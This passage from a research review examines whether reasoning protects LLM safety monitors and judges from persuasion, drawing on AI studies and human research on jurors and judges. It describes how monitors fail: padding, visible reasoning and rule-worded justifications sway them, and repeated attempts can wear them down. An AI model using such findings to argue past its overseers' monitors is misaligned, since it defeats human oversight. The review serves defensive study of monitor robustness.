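The irrelevant sentence is a useful comparison because it contains nothing persuasive. Without thinking, the judge was 2.6 points less consistent under a false majority than under an irrelevant sentence, and with thinking the gap was still 2.0 points. Most of the 5.2-point gain from thinking under a false majority therefore looks like a general improvement in consistency rather than resistance to majorities. On safety pairs, the gap shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3, which is better evidence of resistance. But if safety pairs made up a quarter of the sample, three points is fewer than ten verdicts.

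In the safety category, a written rubric helped the 4B and 1.7B judges more than thinking did. The 4B judge chose the better answer in 84.2% of safety pairs with neither, in 87.7% with thinking, and in 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking. The rubrics set out what a proper refusal contains, which half-hearted refusals to mark down, and when refusing is a mistake. For the 1.7B judge, thinking added almost nothing (71.6% to 71.7%), while the rubric raised accuracy to 84.5%. The 0.6B judge did worse than guessing with either thinking or the rubric.

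Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judging depends on applying specific criteria, which the rubric supplies and open-ended thinking doesn't. The comparison shows that this judge's main difficulty was knowing what to look for. It leaves open whether reasoning helps once the criteria are clear, because they give no result for a judge with both a rubric and a reasoning trace.

### Why consistency is not correctness

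Jayarao and colleagues count a verdict as consistent if it stays the same, even if it was wrong. On 9.6% of safety pairs, the 4B judge was wrong both with and without thinking. Its consistency would rise if it kept those verdicts and fall if a cue happened to correct them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, avoid this problem by measuring bias only on verdicts that were initially correct. They also separate bias, a response to something irrelevant, from error, a failure to recognise which answer is better.

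A judge can also be hard to persuade because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested AI judges in legal disputes with AI advocates on both sides, and found evidence that at least some of the judges that resisted persuasion did so for this reason. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, an instruction to be on guard made the judges more stubborn. It cut harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the rate at which cues corrected wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%.

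Some changes in verdict may also be due to chance. Jayarao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, and they report no rerun on unchanged pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) does report reruns. The median language-model judge from 2026 kept 96% of its verdicts when it saw the same case again, but only 90% after a false majority was added and 78% after an appeal to authority was added.

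### Models that argue with each other

A claim about what most people prefer gives a judge no reasons to examine. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models argue a case instead. They used seven models, three of which could run with thinking on or off, making ten versions. Each version tried to persuade the others and also took a turn as the target, or listener.

The factual questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A listener first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The persuader then wrote a case for a particular wrong option, and the listener answered again. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the listener adopted that option:

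persuasion rate = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = tᵢ]

Here S is the set of cases, ŷᵢ is the listener's final answer in case i, and tᵢ is the option the persuader argued for. The bracket is 1 if ŷᵢ and tᵢ match and 0 otherwise. A listener that switches from the right answer to a third option doesn't count as persuaded, so the flip rate would be slightly higher than the persuasion rate.

In models that could run with or without thinking, turning on the listener's thinking lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points on average. When the listener could also read the persuader's thinking, the drop was 10.4 points. Asking older, non-reasoning models to think step by step also lowered the rate, but by less.

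Reasoning also helped persuaders when the listener could see it, raising the persuasion rate by 21 points on average, about twice what the listener gained by thinking. When the persuader thought privately and sent only its finished case, the effect was small and inconsistent, from a drop of 8.7 points to a rise of 1.7. Zhao and colleagues suspect that thinking sometimes introduced doubts into the case for a wrong answer.

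The measurements have two weaknesses. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D. When the researchers swapped them, the ranking of models held but the rates changed. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some listeners may have got a question right by luck and then missed it the second time, which matters because the effect is only 3.4 points.

### Padding works almost as well as reasons

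Zhao and colleagues then asked why visible thinking is so persuasive. They replaced a persuader's thinking with other text and left its finished case in place. These are the persuasion rates for one pair of models:

| What accompanied the case | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
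| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

The real thinking added 19.5 points and the padding added 16, so about four-fifths of the benefit needed no reasoning. Longer padding was more persuasive, raising the rate from 47.0% at 20 tokens to 67.8% at 1,000. With the total length fixed, stating the conclusion once among padding gave a rate of about 73%, and stating it up to ten times made hardly any difference.

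The listener seems to have registered the conclusion and the amount of text around it, because it would have responded very differently to reasons and to padding if it had followed the argument. It did take in some of the content, since another model's thinking lowered the rate well below its level with the case alone. That thinking probably contradicted the case, and contradiction evidently has some effect even when supporting reasons have little.

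The listener in this experiment was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that doesn't reason and had to answer with a single letter. It wrote no trace in which to adopt a false premise, yet it still gave up correct answers most of the time. This is some evidence against the view that persuasion works through the trace. A single-pass classifier can have the same weakness. Meta's Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% of its correct "harmful" verdicts to "safe" when *Style Over Substance* added a framing that made the reply sound educational.

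But the padding experiment doesn't show that reasoning would have solved the problem, because Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat it with a listener that reasons. A reasoning monitor might notice that the padding is meaningless, or it too might treat length as a sign of care.

### Knowing the answer and using it

Reasoning protects a monitor only if the monitor applies its knowledge, and models often don't. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In some versions, one source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error dozens of times too narrow for the sample.

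When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the margin-of-error claim in isolation, it identified the flaw every time. In the chat, it questioned the statistic in its trace in only 15.4% of cases, and in 65% of those it endorsed the source anyway. In the formula's terms, the model was able to find the flaw 100% of the time, looked 15% of the time, and acted on what it found 35% of those times, so it caught and rejected the bad statistic in about 5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 15%. In one trace, it called the margin suspicious and then relied heavily on the estimate.

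Giving the models a checklist of statistical checks to perform helped some of them but also made them distrust sound statistics. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the source from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows this one. The checklist lowered Opus's reliance by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. They call this blanket scepticism, which seems a little too strong because the first drop was more than twice the second.

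Persuasive explanations also mislead judges that work with images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, judges answered a set of easy questions correctly 93.2% of the time. On those questions, they rejected 84% of planted wrong answers without an explanation, but only 77% of those with a persuasive one. On the study's main questions, asking judges to reason before the verdict didn't remove the effect. Having them answer the question themselves first worked better, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with giving them explanations alone.

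This may be because a judge told to reason about an answer can spend its whole trace on the other party's steps without ever working out its own answer. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether 11 judges, all of which reasoned step by step, were better at judging answers to questions they could answer themselves, after allowing for whether the answer being judged was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, where 0 would be no link and 1 a perfect link. The judges also marked too many answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points.

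Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, and the correlation rose by 0.35 on average. The procedure can therefore force a judge to check independently, but an ordinary reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that it will. The method also depends on the judge being right, because a judge whose own answer is wrong will reject correct work. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of the exam, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly.

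Independence has another drawback for a monitor that must follow someone else's policy. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges often failed to apply an official answer that contradicted what they had learned in training. A safety policy plays the same role as that official answer. A monitor that relies on its own judgment of what is harmful would resist an outsider's argument, but it might also override the operator's written rule.

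Thinking can also improve results without making a model more critical of its own ideas. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models, with thinking on and off, on problems that required finding a hidden rule. With thinking on, the models solved more problems but showed no less confirmation bias, the habit of testing only cases that fit one's current guess.

### Where there is an answer to check

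If independent checking protects a judge, reasoning should help most where the judge can establish the right answer and least where the verdict is a matter of opinion. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. For example, false appeals to authority barely changed DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in maths, but in history it lost about as much accuracy as its non-reasoning counterpart.

Jayarao and colleagues' results show a similar gradient. On reasoning problems such as maths and code, the 4B judge got almost ten pairs right only with thinking for every pair it got right only without thinking. On safety pairs, the ratio was little more than two to one (6.2% of pairs against 2.7%).

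OpenAI researchers found the same divide in models that were answering questions rather than judging them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could think while attackers tried to mislead them. On tasks with one clear right answer, such as arithmetic, attacks generally failed more often when the models thought longer, and in many cases they almost always failed. Extra thinking didn't reliably help with harmful requests, because attackers could find versions of a request that the policy didn't clearly forbid. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models also benefit from more thinking, but not in every setting.

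On matters of opinion, Zhao and colleagues' own data give reasoning less credit than they do. They had listeners rate their agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 and measured how far persuasion moved them:

normalised change = (E − E₀) / (T − E₀)

E₀ is the rating before persuasion, E is the rating after it and T is the persuader's target, so a score of 1 means complete success for the persuader. A separate version of the formula covers ratings that move away from the target. The paper highlights Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, which scored 0.53 with thinking and 0.87 without it when Qwen2.5-7B was the persuader. But thinking lowered the score by only 0.03 or 0.04 against two other persuaders, and it made no difference against DeepSeek-R1.

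Thinking can even make a model easier to sway. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), Qwen3-32B chose between more and less cautious options. Reading positive accounts beforehand raised its share of less cautious choices by 31 percentage points without thinking and by 55 with it. Negative accounts lowered the share by 24 points without thinking and 30 with it, but the gap between those two figures could be chance. The experiment compared the same model with and without thinking, and it is the clearest result here against the idea that thinking protects in general.

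Other work only partly supports the view that reasoning protects a monitor. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning usually made models less likely to give in to a view stated in the prompt. But models gave in much more often on subjective questions, with or without reasoning, and some gave in only when they reasoned. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) varied how much effort it took to check a user's claim, and found that with maximum reasoning, models answered correctly where they had otherwise deferred to the user. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared ways of reducing bias on deliberately misleading pairs of answers, and found that step-by-step reasoning was the best single method for three judges.

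But a right answer doesn't guarantee protection. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models under pressure to accept false claims. The reasoning models were initially less inclined to believe what they read, but pressure increased that inclination by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0 for the others. OpenAI's o3 lost 7 points of accuracy and its non-reasoning GPT-4.1 lost 3.5, although o3 remained more accurate overall.

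These studies test larger models than Jayarao and colleagues did, but they mostly measure how models answer questions or respond to users. None of them compares a current leading model with reasoning on and off while it acts as a safety monitor, so the size of reasoning's effect in that role is unknown.

### What kind of question a safety verdict is

Some safety verdicts depend on facts that a monitor may be able to find in the record, such as whether an agent sent a file to an outside address or whether a second copy of a database exists. Reasoning should help with these verdicts, especially if the monitor has to connect several steps of a long trajectory.

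Other cases depend on how to read a rule. Zaremba and colleagues note that even human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer describes a harmful activity only in general terms or in enough detail to help someone carry it out. AI judges are also easier to sway in disputed cases. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), challenges flipped 43% of verdicts on pairs where the judges had initially agreed and 75% where they had disagreed, though the second group had only 17 pairs.

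An embedded justification targets this second kind of verdict, so reasoning probably protects a monitor least against it. Such an argument can lead to a wrong answer even on a factual question. For example, Zhao and colleagues asked which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics, and the persuader argued for humans on the grounds that a virus has to adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic. In its trace, the listener accepted this true point and then answered a question about where viruses adapt instead of where they come from.

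Whoever writes the policy partly determines how much of a verdict is open to interpretation. If the rule refers only to "customer data", the monitor has to decide whether ten-year-old records count, and the agent's argument may supply the answer. Writing "customer records of any age" instead lets the monitor check the argument against the text. This may be why a written rubric helped Jayarao and colleagues' safety judge more than thinking did.

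## How deliberation affects human judges and jurors

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested experimentally whether thinking harder about a message makes people easier or harder to persuade. They found that this depends on the argument and on whether the person can see what is wrong with it. Other researchers later tested jurors and trial judges, whose work resembles a safety monitor's because they apply a rule to a case that somebody wants decided a particular way.

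### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the best-known theory in this field, the elaboration likelihood model. By "elaboration" they mean thinking about the arguments in a message. People who do this take the "central route", weighing the arguments and changing their minds if the arguments seem good. Everyone else takes the "peripheral route" and goes by a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the length of the message. People take the central route only if they are both willing and able to think about the arguments.

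*Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976), by Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock, tested how people's ability to think about a message affects whether it persuades them. Students listened to a message while keeping track of flashes on a screen, which came more often for some students than for others. More distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, because it kept students from thinking of objections to the weak arguments and from seeing the merits of the strong ones.

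Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied willingness instead. They played 145 students a recording that called for a compulsory exam in the final year of university. Half the students read that the change might come the following year, so they could end up sitting the exam themselves, and half read that it would come in ten years. The recording supposedly drew on a report by either a commission under a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. It gave either eight strong arguments, with statistics, or eight weak ones, such as a story about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. These are the students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale:

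| Message | Change next year | Change in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| No message | −0.18 | −0.18 |

When the exam might affect them, better arguments raised the students' scores by 1.1 on average, while a better source raised them by only 0.1. When the exam couldn't affect them, better arguments raised scores by 0.3 and a better source by 0.7. Having something at stake therefore seems to have protected students against weak arguments from an impressive source, which scored −0.38 with a stake and 0.25 without one. It also made them more receptive to strong arguments from schoolchildren, which scored 0.61 with a stake and −0.12 without one.

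Each group had only about 18 students, and neither of the last two differences is statistically significant by itself. The overall pattern is significant, although the part about expertise only just meets the usual threshold for significance.

A little algebra shows why thinking can work in both directions. Let e be the probability that a person thinks the argument through, s the chance that it persuades someone who does, and c the chance that cues alone persuade someone who doesn't:

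P(persuaded) = e × s + (1 − e) × c

Suppose, using invented figures, that cues persuade 40% of people who don't think about an argument. If the argument persuades only 10% of those who do, raising the share who think about it from 20% to 80% cuts the total share persuaded from 34% to 16%. If it persuades 70% of them, the same increase in thinking raises the total from 46% to 64%. More thinking helps the persuader whenever the argument persuades a larger share of those who think about it than cues persuade of those who don't.

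An unsound argument can have a high s. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from those that had mostly produced favourable thoughts in an earlier test, and their weak ones from those that had mostly produced objections. A "strong" argument was therefore one that students found hard to fault. One of them was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities, which a student in a listening booth couldn't check. The model predicts that thinking protects people against arguments whose flaws they can find, but makes them easier to persuade with good-looking arguments that they can't fault.

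Careful listeners may also respond to the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980) found that six arguments persuaded involved listeners more than two did, while the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Uninvolved listeners were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues object that the number of arguments can itself be a cue, because a listener can notice that there are many without assessing any. If so, some of Chaiken's involved listeners were taking a shortcut too, as the AI listener in Zhao and colleagues' experiment did when it responded to meaningless padding.

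### Jurors who cannot follow the testimony

Jurors usually want to reach the right verdict, but a technical case may leave them unable to assess the arguments. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested how jurors decide in that situation. They showed an hour-long video of a civil trial to 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, a third of whom had served on a jury. The plaintiff claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. Depending on the version of the video, his expert witness gave the same information in either everyday words or jargon, and had either an impressive academic career or a modest one. The defence's expert always used jargon and had impressive credentials.

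| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors | Voted for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon, impressive credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain words, impressive credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain words, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

Better credentials almost doubled the jurors' estimate that PCBs were to blame when the expert used jargon, but gave him no advantage when he spoke plainly. In the plain version, the expert with weaker credentials did somewhat better, though that difference could be due to chance.

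The verdicts are weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues suggest. They report a probability of 0.001 that chance alone would produce a gap like the one between 91% and 64%, but the test they name gives about 0.18 for groups of 12 and 16 people. The estimates about PCBs are more convincing because the gap is much larger, though they come from the same few people.

Someone can follow an argument well enough to repeat it and still be unable to judge it. The jurors answered about seven of ten true-or-false questions about the trial correctly, and the groups did equally well, so they hadn't simply missed what the witnesses said. The students in the 1981 experiment also remembered about as many arguments when they had a stake as when they didn't, and how much they remembered was unrelated to whether they agreed.

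The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that cross-examination and opposing expert testimony only sometimes help jurors see flaws in research, and that judges and lawyers also evaluate expert evidence poorly. According to the NSF, the US agency that funded Cooper's research, an expert's pay also influences jurors, and complexity magnifies the effect.

Unlike real jurors, Cooper's jurors gave their verdicts without discussing the case. In *Science in the Jury Box*, mock jurors who heard testimony about DNA evidence understood it better after deliberating together. Cooper and colleagues expected that discussion could either make jurors realise they had been relying on credentials, or show those who had tried to follow the science that nobody agreed about it, leading them to rely on credentials instead.

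### Information that judges are supposed to ignore

Professional judges have training and experience that jurors lack, and courts often assume that judges can disregard improper information. Andrew Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and the law professors Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this assumption in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). They gave written cases to American judges at five training conferences. Some judges read only the admissible facts, while others also read information they were legally required to disregard.

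In one case, a schoolteacher had lost an arm in a traffic accident, and the judge had to set damages for pain and suffering. Some judges learned what the plaintiff had demanded in failed settlement talks, with a reminder that the talks were inadmissible. A demand of $175,000 lowered the average award from $1,396,000 to $612,000, while a demand of $10 million raised it from $808,000 to $2,210,000. Very large awards pull these averages up. The medians moved less, falling from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rising from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one.

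In another case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges had to decide whether a recording of him talking with his lawyer was privileged, meaning that the court couldn't use it. In the recording, he admitted that he had never asked for the credit. Of the judges who knew nothing about the recording, 56% ruled for him, compared with 29% of those who heard about it and declared it privileged, and 25% of those who allowed it as evidence. Declaring the recording privileged barely reduced its effect on the judges' verdicts.

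The recording was the best evidence in the case, and a judge who used it was more likely to reach the true answer, so these judges weren't persuaded by a bad argument. But the experiment shows that people can recognise that they should ignore information and still be influenced by it. An operator who tells a monitor to disregard an agent's excuses is relying on the monitor to avoid the same failure.

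Judges did manage to ignore information they were supposed to disregard in two of the seven cases. They ignored a confession that the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer, and they ignored the results of a search when ruling on whether the police had been entitled to conduct it. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post on the study, reports that 20.7% of judges who knew about a suppressed statement convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who didn't. Both exceptions concern constitutional rules that criminal judges apply routinely. That familiarity may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because judges are familiar with privilege too.

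Jurors also have trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, found that telling jurors to disregard evidence doesn't remove its influence, although they may comply better if the judge explains why it is excluded. The remaining effect is small but robust, according to passages quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, telling jurors that the police had obtained it illegally worked less well than other explanations. Jurors may not see why they should ignore true information because of how it was obtained.

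Warnings about persuasion can also backfire. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reviewed experiments in which people were told to expect a persuasive message. People tend to become defensive when warned that someone is about to attack their views. But a warning that the message is highly persuasive can make them agree before they hear it, because it is less embarrassing to have held a view all along than to be talked into it.

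### Sentences and loaded dice

A settlement demand carries some information about the harm. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, psychologists in Germany, wanted to know whether a meaningless number would also influence legal professionals. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that a person has just considered.

*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which experienced judges read about a rape case. A computer science student with no legal expertise played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. The higher demand lengthened the judges' sentences by almost eight months, about a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

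The next experiments, in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), ruled out the possibility that the figure influenced judges only because they thought even a student might have a reason for it. Practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience sentenced a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. They read that the prosecutor's demand, three or nine months on probation, was a random number that did not reflect any legal expertise. Those given the higher demand still imposed longer sentences. In a further experiment, the participants produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same two totals. The number still influenced their sentences, although 79% of them said afterwards that it was irrelevant to their decision.

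The participants who rolled the dice were junior lawyers, though many retellings call them established judges. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews the whole series and finds that experienced judges' sentences were as biased as those of less experienced participants. The only difference was that the experienced judges felt much more certain of theirs.

Anchoring is hard to explain as a failure to think. Under Petty and Cacioppo's model, people should rely less on a worthless cue when they are motivated to be accurate. But Englich notes that neither motivation nor a warning reduced anchoring in earlier laboratory studies. Participants in the sentencing experiments also had to say whether the demand was too high, too low or about right, so they did think about it. The explanation the researchers favour is that a person who considers whether nine months is right recalls facts that would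 justify a harsh sentence, and those facts then come to mind more easily when the person chooses their own sentence. On this account, the bias results from thinking about the number, so thinking about it for longer may not help.

The broader evidence fits reasonably well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large effect overall (0.825 standard deviations), but the effect was smaller or absent when a number was present and nobody had to compare anything with it. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues analysed experiments on legal decisions and concluded that several conditions may weaken anchoring. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* lists the presence of several prominent numbers as one of these conditions, and quotes their suggestion to tell decision-makers the average damages in similar cases. A relevant number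 gives the judge something to compare the demand with, much as the written rubric did for Jayarao and colleagues' AI judge.

### Having to write reasons

The closest human parallel to a reasoning monitor is a judge who has to write out reasons before deciding. Legal systems often require written reasons in the hope that writing them, and expecting to answer for them, will make judges think more carefully and follow the law more closely (Katz and Zamir, 2025, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*). *Enhancing Justice* (2017), a handbook on bias for judges, lists opinion writing among its remedies, along with reducing time pressure.

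Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing reasons reduces bias among serving Chinese judges. The judges decided a case, and some of them first received material designed to make them dislike the defendant. Separately, some judges had to write their reasons before deciding, while the others went straight to the decision. The material had significantly less influence on the judges who wrote their reasons first.

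A second experiment replaced the writing with a compulsory pause, which reduced the bias similarly, so the benefit may come from taking time rather than from putting reasons into words. In a third experiment, the judges decided but left the writing to somebody else, as judges do when clerks draft their opinions. This made the bias worse. Judges may feel less need to have reasons for a decision when they know someone else will find them.

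This is the best evidence from human judges that reasoning before a verdict protects the verdict. But the judges were resisting their dislike of the defendant, which comes with no argument and looks bad in a written decision. A judge who tries to justify a decision by the defendant's unpleasantness will notice that it isn't in the law. An embedded justification is already written in the language of the rule, so a judge could copy it into the written reasons without the same embarrassment.

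Written reasons can also leave out what influenced the judge. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured one side and which legally irrelevant personal characteristics the defendant had. The rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned those characteristics.

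Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) ran the same kind of experiment with Chinese judges and found that precedent significantly influenced their decisions. The judges also spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes. But they rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most say that precedent plays at most a marginal part in their work. The American judges, by contrast, wrote about a precedent that hadn't affected their decisions. In both countries, the judges' stated reasons followed the conventions for what a judgment may cite.

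*Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports that Chinese judges under the influence of improper factors used a range of legal techniques to justify their decisions. A reader who checked each judgment for legal errors might find none, because there is usually more than one respectable way to reason about a case.

The American result needs some caution, because 32 judges is a small sample and a later experiment didn't find the same kind of bias. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, registered their plan in advance and gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the decision, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The earlier result may have been due to chance or to its unusual case, which came from an international tribunal.

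These findings don't contradict Liu's, because Spamann and Klöhn compared defendants and didn't compare judges who wrote reasons with judges who wrote none. Writing may have reduced a bias that would otherwise have been larger. Writing reasons can improve a decision even when the reasons don't accurately explain it. Similarly, a safety monitor's reasoning trace could be useful to the monitor but mislead anyone who audits it.

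### Thinking in defence of a belief

Thinking hard may just make people better at defending what they already believe. The best-known evidence is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues. They showed Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread. When the table described a test of a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it correctly more often. When the same numbers described the effect of a gun ban on crime, numerical skill helped mainly when the right answer suited the reader's politics. So conservatives and liberals who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who weren't. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people check a result closely only if they dislike it.

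Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook found more favourable evidence for deliberation in *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020). Participants first judged news headlines under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then judged them again without those constraints. Reconsidering reduced their belief in false headlines and had little effect on their belief in true ones. It reduced belief even in false headlines that suited their politics, where motivated thinking should have increased it.

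Kahan's study compares people of differing skill, who also differ in education, interest in politics and much else. Bago's compares the same people's judgments after less and more thinking, so it is closer to a same-base comparison. Kahan's result has also been hard to replicate. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. For now, the claim that thinking generally entrenches people's views looks weaker than the claim that it helps them reject falsehoods, at least ones as easy to recognise as many fake headlines.

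How much people know about a topic may determine whether deliberation makes them fairer or more biased. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, argues that having something at stake makes people weigh arguments fairly only when they know little about the topic, and its two experiments gave this some support. People who know a lot are better equipped both to spot bad arguments and to explain away good ones.

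An earlier decision can have the same effect as a belief. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge’s brain with science* describes a Swedish experiment in which judges decided whether to convict defendants who had been refused bail. Judges who had refused bail themselves were almost three times as likely to convict as judges who heard that a colleague had refused it. That fits the idea that people stand by their own conclusions. But the judges who refused bail may have been those who found the evidence most convincing, and so would have convicted more often anyway.

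### How monitors differ from people

Petty and colleagues changed how much students thought by giving some of them a personal stake, an exam they might have to sit. Real judges have reputations and courts of appeal to think about. A monitor has no equivalent stake, since its developer sets how much it reasons, and it will produce a long trace for a trivial case if configured to. The elaboration likelihood model's account of willingness to think therefore applies poorly to monitors. Its account of ability applies better, because a monitor that can't assess a technical claim is in much the same position as Cooper's jurors.

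People also get tired, although the most famous evidence of this in judges is doubtful. A study of parole hearings found that the share of favourable decisions fell from 65% at the start of a session to 5% at the end, and many readers attributed this to hunger. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* used simulations to argue that the effect is overestimated, and Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that a psychological cause couldn't produce a fall that large. Tiredness probably affects judges, but much less than the study suggests. A monitor that starts each case afresh doesn't tire from one case to the next, so its verdicts shouldn't get worse over the day.

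Because the monitor starts afresh with each case, it also has no earlier decision of its own to defend, unlike the Swedish judges. But a human judge who refused a request in the morning would recognise a reworded version in the afternoon and wonder why it had come back. A monitor will treat each version as new unless its operator supplies a record of past requests.

Software trying to get past a safety monitor can keep trying new arguments, whereas a lawyer who fails to convince a jury can't try again with the same jury. The experiments on judges and jurors also gave each person only one case and one attempt at persuasion. Halving an argument's chance of success would be a large improvement in a courtroom, but software that can send a monitor requests all day would just need about twice as many attempts.

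Juries also differ from one another, so an argument that works on one may fail on the next. Copies of a monitor, however, share the same weaknesses, so an argument that persuades one is likely to persuade the others.

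## Whether written reasoning changes the verdict at all

The arguments for and against reasoning monitors both assume that the reasoning trace affects the verdict. If the verdict is fixed before the monitor starts writing, the trace can neither lead it to accept a bad argument nor help it catch one. Researchers have tested whether the trace matters by training the same model with and without traces, and by looking for signs of the verdict inside a model before it has written anything.

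### The same model with and without a trace

Na's two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1.24 billion parameters, give the cleanest comparison. Na scored them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The version that wrote a trace scored 81.35 out of 100, and the version that gave only the verdict scored 81.42. Both figures average three training runs, and scores typically varied by up to 0.4 between runs, so the difference is too small to favor either version. With T5-base, an older and smaller model, writing a trace lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na treats that result as weaker evidence because models of this design can go wrong when they build on their own earlier output.

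Na concludes that the finding also holds at three billion parameters, but reports no version without traces at that size. Na instead compares GuardReasoner-3B, another group's reasoning monitor, with Na's own single-pass classifier, which has 395 million parameters. GuardReasoner-3B scored 82.50 and the classifier scored 82.90, but the two monitors differ in much more than whether they reason.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. They trained the model separately on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. With ordinary training, learning to write a simple reasoning trace before the verdict lowered F1 in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 28.6 points.

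Islam and colleagues blame the way ordinary training averages errors, which gives every token in the target text the same weight. In an invented example where the trace takes up 199 tokens and the verdict one, the verdict gets half a per cent of the weight. They then averaged the errors separately within each part of the output, which gave the verdict far more weight. The model with a simple trace now beat the model without one in seven of the nine combinations. They didn't try the new weighting on a model without traces, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with reasoning. But Na seems to have trained traces and verdicts together in the ordinary way, so may have underestimated what a reasoning monitor can do.

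### What resampling can and cannot show

Na also discusses an argument from information theory. A monitor computes its trace R from the input X, so the trace can't contain anything about the correct verdict Y that wasn't already in the input:

I(Y; R | X) = 0

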